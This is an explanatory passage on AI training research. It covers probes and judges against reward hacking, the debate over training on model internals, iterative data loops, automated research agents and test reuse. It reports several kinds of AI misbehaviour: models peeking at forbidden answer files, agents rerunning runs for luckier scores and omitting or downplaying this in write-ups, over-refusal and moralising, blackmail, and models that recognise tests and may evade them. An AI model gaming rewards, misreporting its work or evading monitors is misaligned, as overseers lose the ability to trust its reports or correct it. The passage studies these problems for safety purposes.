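Wong and colleagues measured a detector's influence by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before hacking appeared. When this ratio was higher, there was less hacking, but the probes also became less reliable. In the most extreme set-up, where the penalty had double weight and rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

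Filtering left the probes as reliable as before, though the model could still learn hacks that the probes had missed from the start. With judges, filtering had no advantage over penalties. Penalties did better in the December results, so the choice depends partly on whether the team still needs the probe for other purposes. A penalty discourages the behaviour more strongly, but filtering is safer for the probe.

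A probe built for one specific hack can be very effective. Wong and colleagues trained one on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place, and no model learned to hack. The probe also suppressed hacking in runs with seven new seeds, but it became noticeably less reliable during them. Few developers could afford to do a large RL run twice, first to build the probe and then to use it.

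Their advice to developers is to:

- choose judges that hold up during training and don't share the same mistakes, and prefer larger ones;
- train probes on examples of the actual hack where possible;
- set the detector to catch most hacks, even if it also flags more honest work;
- filter flagged rollouts when the detector is a probe, and don't penalise them;
- include easier problems, or start with them.

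In the medical environment, changes like these reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses to the level of models trained without the loophole. The judge did this without reducing performance, while the probe reduced performance by 1.2 percentage points. In the biography environment, the improved judge reduced false detail by 86.2 points compared with no monitoring, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. That probe caught 68% of the false biographies in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during RL. Filtering and easier data made its results slightly worse.

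All of this advice comes from tests on one 4-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first, in environments where the researchers knew what the hack was. It is therefore a starting point for a team's own trials. Wong and colleagues say that detectors can't replace carefully designed environments.

A team can also update its list of penalties as training continues. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Dynalize, a method that looks for recurring patterns in a model's replies during RL and adds a penalty for each new one. On a clinical counselling task, replies averaged more than four of the listed patterns under ordinary training and fewer than two under Dynalize. Some patterns persisted despite the penalties, so the list tended to grow. These averages include only patterns that Dynalize had found, and others may have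 replaced them.

### Probes as rewards against hallucination

A probe can also provide a reward for good behaviour. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this approach at Goodfire to reduce hallucinations, or confident false claims, in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Checking every claim during RL would have required a capable model with web search. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for a limited set of responses, then trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. The method works as follows:

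1. One probe finds the factual claims in a response, and another estimates which are false.
2. For each suspect claim, the model chooses whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, and writes a short passage doing so.
3. A third probe scores withdrawals, and a fourth scores corrections.
4. The reward combines that score with marks for being readable and on topic.

The reward comes from probes applied to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text, so training can raise the reward only by changing what the trained model writes. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

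The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer false claims by itself, and a company that used the new weights without running the probes alongside would get only that part. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the response as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the response more accurate. The last 13 came from the corrections themselves. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post about the paper, reports that inserting corrections had a similar indirect effect of 24.9 points even with the untrained model. The system also needed up to 32 attempts at each correction to reach 58%.

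That smaller gain seems real. The trained model made about as many factual claims per response as the original, so it didn't improve simply by claiming less. Its scores on most standard benchmarks barely moved, though it lost two points on the general knowledge test MMLU. Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so any consistent mistakes it makes could go unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues did check some of its output by hand.

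After training, they moved the reward probes from the frozen copy to the trained model, and the probes chose corrections equally well. They tested this on only one seed and say longer training could change the result.

### Rewarding a model for not peeking

In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues published Goodfire's main paper on the subject, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model has to reach a target number. The prompt gives a range containing the target and includes an instruction not to open a separate file that contains the exact answer. The model gets more reward for solving a puzzle in fewer attempts, so it has an incentive to open the file.

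Their penalty has no threshold. The model attempts each puzzle 32 times, and m is the highest probe score anywhere in a rollout:

new reward = r − λ × (m − average m) / standard deviation of m

The average and standard deviation are those of the 32 attempts, and λ is at most 0.4. An attempt one standard deviation above the average loses up to 0.4 in reward, and one equally far below gains the same amount. This method needs no cut-off, but some attempts lose reward even when none of the 32 involved peeking. To limit this effect, λ is smaller when the original rewards hardly differ.

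Ordinary RL raised the rate of peeking from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With the probe penalty, peeking nearly disappeared, and the model honestly solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles. A penalty based on a random direction in the activations had no effect, so the improvement depended on the probe's information. Both behaviours carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, which the models had never trained on. Models from ordinary RL peeked 99% of the time, while those trained with the probe penalty peeked at most 0.4% of the time.

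Filtering out the rollouts that had peeked worked in only one of three seeds, much worse than perfect filtering did in December. One likely reason is that this model already peeked fairly often before training, which filtering does nothing to discourage, while Qwen3-4B almost never tampered with its tests.

The puzzles also made honesty unusually easy, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. A model that noticed this could earn the maximum reward without peeking. By the expected-reward argument, a penalty should work best when there is an easy honest alternative like this, which real software tasks rarely offer.

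Fel and colleagues also checked what the probe could still detect. In one version, the optimiser could lower the penalty directly by adjusting the activations that the probe read. Peeking stopped, but the probe's accuracy on a fixed set of rollouts fell from 98% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. In the other versions, where the probe's score only changed the reward, accuracy ended between 87% and 90%. A newly fitted probe reached 97% or 98% in every case.

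They found a similar difference when they trained two other models to avoid harmful answers, using one seed per setting. Rewards from a frozen copy cut the harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01 and left the original probe nearly as accurate as before. Although the probe still worked, the models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests that merely sounded dangerous. With longer training, they began to produce long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which counted as harmless.

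In Booth's TIME report, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, the computer scientist Naomi Saphra calls the work a possible breakthrough but says its usefulness depends partly on how much effort it takes to identify the right internal patterns. Fel and colleagues thank Saphra for commenting on the manuscript. According to Booth, the models were roughly 1/300th the size of the largest current ones.

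### Should training use a model's internals at all?

Some AI safety researchers call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". *goodfire and training on interpretability* argues that optimising against any interpretability tool eventually makes the tool worse. If so, developers could lose the ability to check whether a model that behaves well is safe.

Nanda, who also worked on the Qwen3-4B follow-up, defends research on the technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Some goals, such as acting well for the right reasons and not because someone is watching, are hard to specify through behaviour alone. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. The detector also doesn't have to withstand every possible pressure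 if the model has another good way to do the task, as in Goodfire's puzzles, because it then only has to make cheating the less attractive option.

Critics replied in the comments that it is important to have a detector that training has never touched. They argued that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its internals, but one who trains on the internals and sees no bad signs there has nothing further to check. One critic also expected companies to adopt any useful method until somebody proved that it hid problems, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that internals are a broad category, and that if one kind of probe stops working, other tools may still work.

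Goodfire's proposal to train with one set of tools and test with another relies on the same hope. The split is also practical, because tools used during training run constantly and have to be fast, while those used in a final test can be slower and more thorough. Goodfire suggests, for example, using sparse autoencoders during training and saving AI agents that investigate a model's internals for the test. It also admits that interpretability tools tend to share assumptions about how models represent things, which limits how independent the two sets can be.

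A detector that played no part in training can still share the weaknesses of the one the model trained against, as the Qwen3-4B follow-up shows. Wong and colleagues took rollouts from runs in which the training judge's accuracy had dropped by 43% and gave them to three judges that hadn't been used in training. Those judges' accuracy had dropped by 30% to 34%. All of these judges read text rather than activations, so the result doesn't establish whether interpretability tools would have the same problem.

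Fel and colleagues accept that training can degrade a probe. They argue that the changes they observed leave traces a suitable detector can find, so developers should study the risk rather than avoid the method. Their refitted probes are good evidence for this, at least in small models. But fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour, so a team has to know what it is looking for, and the critics worry mostly about behaviour that nobody has identified. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for the largest models and training runs.

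Even supporters disagree about whether to update a probe during the run. In some of Goodfire's image experiments, regular updates made the intervention more effective. Nanda also expects updating to be more effective, but considers it more dangerous because it may produce models that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, a team can probably still fit a new one at the end of the run.

A more cautious approach is to keep the detector out of the reward and use it as an alarm. When the share of flagged rollouts rises, the team pauses the run, finds and repairs the environments where the model is learning the behaviour, and resumes from an earlier checkpoint. The detector still influences training because the team acts on what it finds, but the training pressure to evade it is much weaker, and people read the rollouts before anything changes. This seems the better default for a probe that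 a developer also hopes to use in the final safety tests, until there is evidence from larger models.

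## Repeating the loop, by hand and with AI agents

One repair is rarely enough. Once the coding assistant has learned to ask before deleting files, the next test may show that it asks too often or has become worse at something else. Unlike a team using a linear pipeline, which has only one round, a team that repeats the loop has to decide which weights to start each round from, how much old data to keep using, what to write down and when to stop.

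### Continuing or restarting

In each round, a team can either continue training its latest checkpoint on new data or restart from the same early checkpoint with a revised dataset. The early checkpoint can be one saved after pre-training, so restarting doesn't have to mean training from scratch.

Continuing needs less compute. If each of k rounds adds n examples and the team never drops any, the number of examples it has to train on is:

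continuing: k × n

restarting: n + 2n + … + kn = n × k(k + 1)/2

If each of five rounds adds 10,000 examples, continuing from the previous model means training on 50,000 examples in total, while restarting on all the data collected so far means training on 150,000. But restarting removes the effect of any examples the team has deleted, and it makes rounds easier to compare. A continued model has trained for longer with each round, so it may improve for that reason alone.

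### LoopTool continues from the last checkpoint

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LoopTool*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to call tools, which means turning a request such as "show me all my tickets" into a correct command for another program. They used RL, with a reward of 1 if the command matched a reference answer and 0 if it didn't. Each round used 18,304 examples and went as follows:

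1. Train the latest checkpoint on the round's data, going through it twice.
2. Have the model answer all the training examples again.
3. Where its answer differs from the reference, ask a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which is right. If the reference is wrong, replace it with the model's answer. If both are wrong, drop the example.
4. Have Qwen3-32B write four variants of each failed or corrected example, with the same difficulty in a different situation.
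5. Build the next dataset from the failed and corrected examples, the variants, old examples that the model got right but was unsure about, and some original examples it hasn't trained on yet.

On BFCL-v3, a benchmark with nearly 5,000 tool-calling tests, the original model scored 65.19% when Zhang and colleagues ran it themselves. Over the four rounds, the score rose to 71.20%, 73.00%, 74.34% and 74.93%, with a smaller gain each time.

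Zhang and colleagues trained a comparison model for as long as the LoopTool model, but only on the original examples. It stopped improving by the second round and got worse after the third. They think it had learned all it could from the fixed data and begun to overfit, while the data matched its current weaknesses less and less. The comparison shows that extra training on the old data would not have produced LoopTool's later gains.

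They also removed or replaced parts of the method in the second and third rounds:

| Version | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.00 | 74.34 |
| No checking of reference answers | 71.30 | 72.61 |
| No variants | 71.50 | 73.12 |
| Variants replaced by repeats of the failed and corrected examples | 72.38 | 73.43 |
| Variants replaced by more examples the model was unsure about | 72.50 | 73.28 |
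| Unsure examples replaced by random ones the model got right | 72.31 | 73.50 |

Checking the reference answers mattered most. Without this check, the loop treats a wrong reference as a failure of the model and writes four more examples based on the mistake. The version with no variants also had a much smaller dataset, so the two replacement versions are fairer comparisons. Compared with those, the variants added 0.5 to 0.6 points in the second round and 0.9 to 1.1 in the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models don't master hard examples just by repeating them. With that many tests, though, chance typically shifts the gap between two independent scores by about 0.9 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

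Because the failures came from the training examples, the benchmark did not influence the choice of data, which makes the overall gain more believable. One category got worse. The model made a suitable call in 61.11% of the cases that needed one, down from 77.78%, though it got better at avoiding irrelevant calls. This looks like overcorrection, but the category probably has only 18 cases, since every score in it is a multiple of one eighteenth, and the drop would then be just three cases.

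### MM-DataLoop restarts from the base model

Peng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *MM-DataLoop*, ran 34 rounds on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that answers questions about images. Each round started from the same base weights and trained a new adapter, a small set of added weights, while the base weights stayed fixed. Only the data changed by design. One round has six stages:

1. Observe: run the model kept from earlier rounds on five benchmarks and record its scores and errors.
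2. Diagnose: sort the errors using five labels, such as "hallucination" or "reasoning-skip".
3. Plan: look up rules saved from earlier rounds and propose changes to the data.
4. Execute: build the new dataset and train a fresh adapter on it.
5. Verify: test the result on the same five benchmarks.
6. Reflect: choose what to carry forward, record the outcome, and add, narrow or retire rules.

Language models helped with the diagnosis and planning, and researchers took part in the decisions.

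The base model averaged 57.72%. In the second round, Peng and colleagues added 30,000 examples with long answers, and the average dropped to 44.70%. It recovered to 57.97% by the fifth round. Restarting helped because the later models did not inherit the damaged weights. The best average, 63.04%, came in round 33.

About 70% of the total gain came from one benchmark, MMBench, and two of the five scores fell slightly. In round 29, which scored almost as well as round 33, the model had improved on multiple-choice questions but become worse at questions with free-form answers. Part of the gain may therefore reflect skill at the multiple-choice format. The same benchmarks were also used both to guide the search and to compute the final scores, which tends to inflate those scores.

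Choosing the data clearly helped. Training on the 141,052 examples from round 29 gave a score of 62.95%, while training on nearly 497,000 uncurated examples gave 60.10% and took three times as many steps. The evidence that the diagnoses helped is much weaker. Round 29 removed 9,967 examples that a verifier model had flagged. When Peng and colleagues removed the same number at random instead, three attempts scored 62.93%, 62.87% and 62.42%. They also compared eight guided rounds with two sets of eight random changes to the data. The guided rounds produced the highest single score, but both random sets had higher averages, and statistical tests found no significant difference between guided and random search.

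### Choosing between the designs

LoopTool's larger gain doesn't show that continuing is better, because the two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of training, and neither tested both approaches.

Restarting suits a team that wants to compare datasets or suspects that some of its data are harmful, as long as each run is short, such as training an adapter on a 0.8-billion-parameter model. Continuing makes more sense in a long RL run, where the useful examples depend on what the model can already do. LoopTool chose its fourth dataset to suit the model from round three, and the same examples might be too hard for the original model.

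A team can also continue training the current model while it searches for repairs, then retrain once from a clean checkpoint on the final data. If the retrained model does equally well, the team knows its result doesn't depend on a forgotten detail of an earlier round.

### How much old data to keep

A model that trains only on its latest failures can lose skills it had before. The usual protection is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new data. Developers can also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point:

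loss = loss on new examples + β × distance from the starting model

The distance is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities for the next word-piece differ. A larger β preserves more of the old behaviour but makes the new behaviour harder to learn.

LoopTool used no such penalty. In its fourth round, about 48% of the examples came from the previous round's data, 45% were new variants and 8% were original examples the model hadn't trained on. It left out old examples that the model answered correctly and confidently. On six tests of other abilities, such as maths and coding, the final model did better than the original on five and 0.35 points worse on one, so it apparently forgot little.

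AdaTest, the testing tool described earlier, used equal parts of new tests and original training data. One researcher's proposal for making a small model more honest reserved about 30% of the training text for preserving the model's ordinary answers. None of these figures comes from an experiment that varied only the share of old data, so they are starting points at best. A team can try two or three shares in short runs and choose the smallest that keeps its regression test results steady.

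### What to record and when to stop

MM-DataLoop's saved rules are a good model for a team's notes. Each rule is saved with the conditions under which it applies, the rounds that support or contradict it, whether it is still active, what to do about it and where it came from. After a bug put image markers in the wrong place in round 3, Peng and colleagues added an automatic check, and the error didn't recur in the rounds they reviewed. Failed rounds are worth recording too. An attempt to rewrite answers changed about 87% of them, so a later filter removed doubtful examples and left the remaining answers unchanged.

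For each round, the team also needs to record the starting checkpoint, the exact data, the settings, the seed, the number of training steps and the tests that influenced its choices. It should count its attempts as well, because the best of many is partly lucky. If scores are normally distributed, the best of eight will be about 1.4 standard deviations above their average even if all eight changes are equally good. The best of MM-DataLoop's eight guided rounds was 1.5 standard deviations above their average.

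The team can set a stopping rule before the search begins by deciding the smallest gain worth having and how many rounds in a row it will go without one. It reruns an apparent winner with new seeds before counting the gain. MM-DataLoop's top three rounds were within 0.09 points of each other, far less than the spread among the three random deletions, so choosing between them on score would be pointless. The team should also stop, or go back, if the main score rises while the regression suite gets worse.

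### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave most of the loop to AI agents. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in documents. For each, they picked an open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve. The search, run by agents based on Claude, worked like this:

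1. Four agents survey the published research and write instructions for reproducing its methods.
2. Five other agents work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, then describes its proposed method in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor model reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The method trains the original model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
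5. A separate program scores the new model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores levelled off. This design restarts from the same weights but carries forward the code and notes. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

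For example, going from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so it is zero if the score on any one benchmark fails to improve.

The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. Another benchmark was hidden from them entirely, in files they had no permission to read. For each of the ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on this hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden results to choose one of the leading methods for each failure, so they needed another test for those methods. They used Petri, a tool for automated behavioural audits, and saw improvements on almost every failure at each conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though these were still small by current standards.

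People decided what would count as success in the agents' search, and the choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When the agents had only one benchmark for hidden instructions, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second and widened it by 11.9% on a third.

People also had to anticipate the side effects. In a longer search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48.02, more than twice the eventual winner's 21.61, but Chen and colleagues' rules disqualified it because it refused too many harmless requests. In the main study, 63% of the methods included replay or a penalty for moving away from the original model. Even so, scores for following instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Such a consistent fall is hard to attribute to luck, but each drop was small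 enough to pass the check, which could only detect losses of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### Human ideas, cheating and a stronger target

Chen and colleagues collected 30 proposals from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each one. The proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal by a much smaller margin, 20%.

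The researchers also never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. So the study is stronger evidence for the value of easily repeated trials than for the agents having better ideas. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent reran essentially the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 as a winning method. These agents often wrote down what they were doing, and a more secretive agent would be harder to catch.

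The study also bears on when to stop. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. On deception, where lower is better, a middling method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On hidden instructions, reaching the middle of the leaderboard brought 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement. Going from the middle to the top may have added little benefit outside the benchmarks, though four methods per failure are too few to be sure. A team could detect this by occasionally testing outside the loop.

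In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is the closest of these studies to debugging a large model during training. But Petri both guided the search and supplied the final score, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through a long run of RL on other tasks.

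### Epoch AI's test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder job that the research group Epoch AI gave agents in October 2026. The agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), addresses the problem that ordinary RL learns only from a score for each attempt, even when an error message explains what went wrong. Its method, SDPO, turns such messages into more detailed training signals.

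Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 processor-hours and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after allowing for how much it slowed training, or 35% on a generous reading. It seems to copy existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get luckier scores, which was also the most common form of cheating in Anthropic's study. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out. Both agents also overstated how original and useful the methods were, so the researchers had to check everything. Newer models, whose training data probably included SDPO, did better but still failed to match the original result.

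The two studies gave agents different kinds of work, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's agents worked on known failures with published remedies, and mostly refined those remedies. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique. Each trial took half an hour, and a separate program scored it. Epoch AI's agents had to find something new and report on it themselves. A debugging team can delegate work like that of Anthropic's agents much more safely, and most routine repairs are of that kind. However, Epoch AI tested only one invention, and Owen and Bye expect models to keep improving quickly.

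### What to delegate

In EvalRx, agents already help diagnose failures, and in *No Second Run* they help trace faulty data, with people approving major repairs. The hardest part to delegate may be deciding when to abandon an idea. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, then never fundamentally changed course. Their own automated reviews found many of the flaws the experts later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents did well at work that people can specify in advance, such as reading papers and running hundreds of experiments.

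For the coding assistant, agents could write candidate examples, train short runs, score them and keep records. The team would choose the tests, including tests for needless questions and lost coding skills, and decide when an approach to the repair has failed. The team would also rerun the best repair with new seeds and from a clean checkpoint, because an agent may not report how many attempts it took.

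## What a passed test shows after the model was trained on earlier results

Passing a test is evidence that a model is sound only to the extent that a faulty model would have failed. Suppose a sound version of the coding assistant would pass a safety test 95% of the time and a faulty version 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the assistant is sound by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Now suppose the team tests successive checkpoints and changes the training after each result, until even a faulty version would pass 90% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. In a linear pipeline, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75 because nobody has used the test before.

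A debugging loop can make a faulty model more likely to pass a test if the team selects a checkpoint that happens to pass, trains on cases like those in the test, or teaches the model to recognise tests. Fresh questions of the same kind will reveal that a checkpoint passed by luck, but they may not reveal the faults of a model trained on many such questions, because it can handle that type and still misbehave elsewhere. A model that recognises tests may pass any new one that looks like a test.

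### Picking the best of twenty checkpoints

Suppose that each of twenty checkpoints truly fails 10% of the time, and the team runs them all on 200 prompts. By chance alone, a score typically varies by

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

The best of twenty independent scores lies, on average, about 1.9 times that distance from the true rate:

10% − 1.9 × 2.1 ≈ 6%

The winning checkpoint seems to fail 6% of the time, but on 200 new prompts it would fail 10% of the time on average. If the release limit were 7%, each checkpoint would have about a 9% chance of meeting it, and the chance that at least one of the twenty met it would be 86%.

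Choosing the checkpoint with the best score still helps if the checkpoints really differ. Suppose the true failure rates of twenty checkpoints vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best scorer will have a measured failure rate of about 5% and a true rate of about 7.5%. It is better than the average checkpoint, but its measured advantage is about twice its real one.

This kind of error is limited in size. With a hundred equally bad checkpoints, the best would show about 5%, and with a thousand, about 4%. On a test with 2,000 prompts, the best of twenty would show 8.8%. Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to fail on the same prompts, so testing twenty of them gives fewer than twenty independent chances of a lucky result.

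### When results shape the next model

The calculation above assumes that the twenty checkpoints would have been the same whatever the test had shown. Statisticians call such a set of comparisons fixed, or non-adaptive. If k fixed models take a test with n independently drawn questions, then

chance that any score is wrong by more than ε ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 test questions, a team can be 95% sure that the scores of 20 models are all within 1.8 points of their true values. With 1,000 models, the margin grows only to 2.3 points. The guarantee covers every model, so it covers whichever one the team picks.

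Test scores become less reliable once the team uses earlier results to design the next model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case in a competition where entrants submit lists of answers and see their scores. An entrant submits random guesses, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. Each of those lists matches slightly more than half of the hidden answers, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 400 random lists against 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers are enough for a score of about 57%, although the entrant has learned nothing about the task and would get 50% on new questions. With k submissions and n hidden answers, the error from this attack grows with √(k/n), whereas the error for models fixed before any scores are seen grows with √(log k / n).

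A test score can be too high without anyone cheating. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst keeps the attributes whose link with the label looks similar in both sets, then combines the 500 strongest into a classifier, which is a common way to build one. The classifier's accuracy on the test set was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The score was too high because the test set had helped to choose the attributes.

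### Four ways to protect a reused test

An earlier paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, works out how many test items an analyst needs to answer m questions, each with an error of at most τ. A question here could be "How often does this checkpoint fail?" Leaving out constant factors, the requirements are:

| How the analyst asks and gets answers | Test items needed |
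|---|---|
| All questions fixed in advance | log m / τ² |
| Questions depend on earlier answers, exact scores | Can grow in proportion to m |
| The same, with random noise added to each score | √m × (log m)^1.5 / τ^2.5 |
| Questions change in only r rounds, with a procedure that checks for overfitting | r × log m / τ² |

The simplest protection is to use new test items for every question, so the number of items needed can grow with the number of questions, m. Adding noise to the reported results needs fewer items when there are many questions. The noise hides small chance features of the test set, so training can't fit the next model to them. Limiting the number of rounds is the easiest protection to apply to debugging. A team that runs 40 tests on 10 checkpoints asks 400 questions, but if it changes the training only five times, it has had about five rounds.

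The 2015 paper's main proposal, Thresholdout, lets an analyst look freely at one dataset while protecting another. It works as follows:

1. The analyst asks for a model's score.
2. The program compares the score on the open data with the score on the protected data.
3. If they are close, say within 4 points, it returns the score on the open data.
4. If they are further apart, it returns the protected score with some noise and deducts one from a budget.
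5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The comparison in step 2 also includes some noise. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings in these experiments than their proof requires, so the results are encouraging but lack the proof's full guarantee. A debugging team could use the same idea by reading every failure on a working set and learning only whether the results on a protected set are roughly the same.

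Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so entrants can't learn from small fluctuations. Its worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(kn)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test answers. With 4,000 answers, going from 400 submissions to 1,600 raises that bound by about 3%, while the error from the attack on exact scores can double. The Ladder tracks only the best result so far, so it would suit a release test better than a regression suite, where a debugging team also needs to know when a model gets worse.

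These are worst cases, and reuse often does less harm. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a competition run by the company Kaggle and found that scores on the reused test and the final test differed by no more than chance would explain. They suggest that people who keep only clear improvements are in effect already using the Ladder. But Dwork and colleagues report that other Kaggle competitions frequently show significant overfitting, so a team can't assume that reusing its test has done little harm.

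All this theory also assumes that the test items come from the same source as the cases the model will handle in use. It is of little use for judging a model that was trained on near-copies of the test, and of no use for judging one that behaves differently when it detects a test.

### The argument over Claude 4

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 described repeated testing during training, and one critic objected to this in detail. As the critic understood it, Anthropic ran the same tests on many checkpoints, used the results to guide training, and would stop once the model passed enough of them. Any model released that way is guaranteed to pass its tests. The critic described two kinds of bad model that would get through. One knows it is being tested and behaves well to get released. The other has learned to behave well only in the tested situations and keeps its bad tendencies everywhere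 else.

The critic doubted that Claude Opus 4 was actually deceptive, but found little in the system card to rule it out. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, had examined an early checkpoint and advised against releasing it, but did not receive the final one to test. Anthropic had looked systematically for evaluation awareness in only one of its assessments, by counting how often the model said, unprompted, that a scenario seemed fake. The critic asked for tests that were not used to guide training, and for an explanation of what each experiment would have shown if the model had been misaligned.

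A co-author of the assessment replied that this was mostly not what had happened. Anthropic had relied less on fixed sets of questions than on searches, by people and by other models, for inputs that make the model misbehave. One such search found that Opus 4 sometimes took drastic action on its own initiative, and Anthropic never built a fixed test for this. Anthropic documented some behaviours without trying to fix them specifically. It tried to make Claude better behaved in general, but didn't specifically try to remove the blackmail, because it didn't understand the cause. The only fix available would have been to train on data of the same kind as the test, which the team considered "an unacceptably narrow patch". The co-author accepted that the description fitted some more mundane behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests.

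The co-author also conceded that, with adaptive searches, a team that kept training until the tests passed would instead keep training until its best searches found nothing, and much of the criticism would apply again. The meaning of a clean result always depends on how strong the search was. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, looked almost immune to Gray Swan's older attacker but not to the stronger one.

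The criticism is right about the consequences of such a process, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic used it for Opus 4. The released model still had the very high blackmail rate described earlier, and a company that kept retraining until every test passed is unlikely to have published that. The reply makes a good case that no targeted fix affected the blackmail result. For the rest, readers have to trust the co-author's memory. In the first version of the reply, the co-author wrote that Anthropic had not tried to reduce the drastic initiative, but later corrected this after recalling some mitigation that had probably done little. If someone who helped write the assessment can misremember which findings changed the training, the company needs a written record of those changes.

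The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The co-author stressed that the assessment wasn't a safety case, meaning a structured argument that the model is safe to release. Anthropic's main argument for safety was that Opus 4 lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The co-author agreed that the methods would be insufficient for future models that can hide their intentions. A passed test can be weaker evidence if the release decision doesn't depend on it, but that argument will no longer hold as models become more capable.

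### Sonnet 4.5 notices the tests

Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on near-copies of its tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* states that one set of scenarios used to study the model came from a source very similar to its training data. In the blackmail test and two related ones, the model took deceptive actions twice in about 52,000 attempts. Some of that improvement was real, but the model was also more open than its predecessors about recognising tests. In about 13% of transcripts from the automated audit, it refused or objected, saying that the situation looked like a test or a trick.

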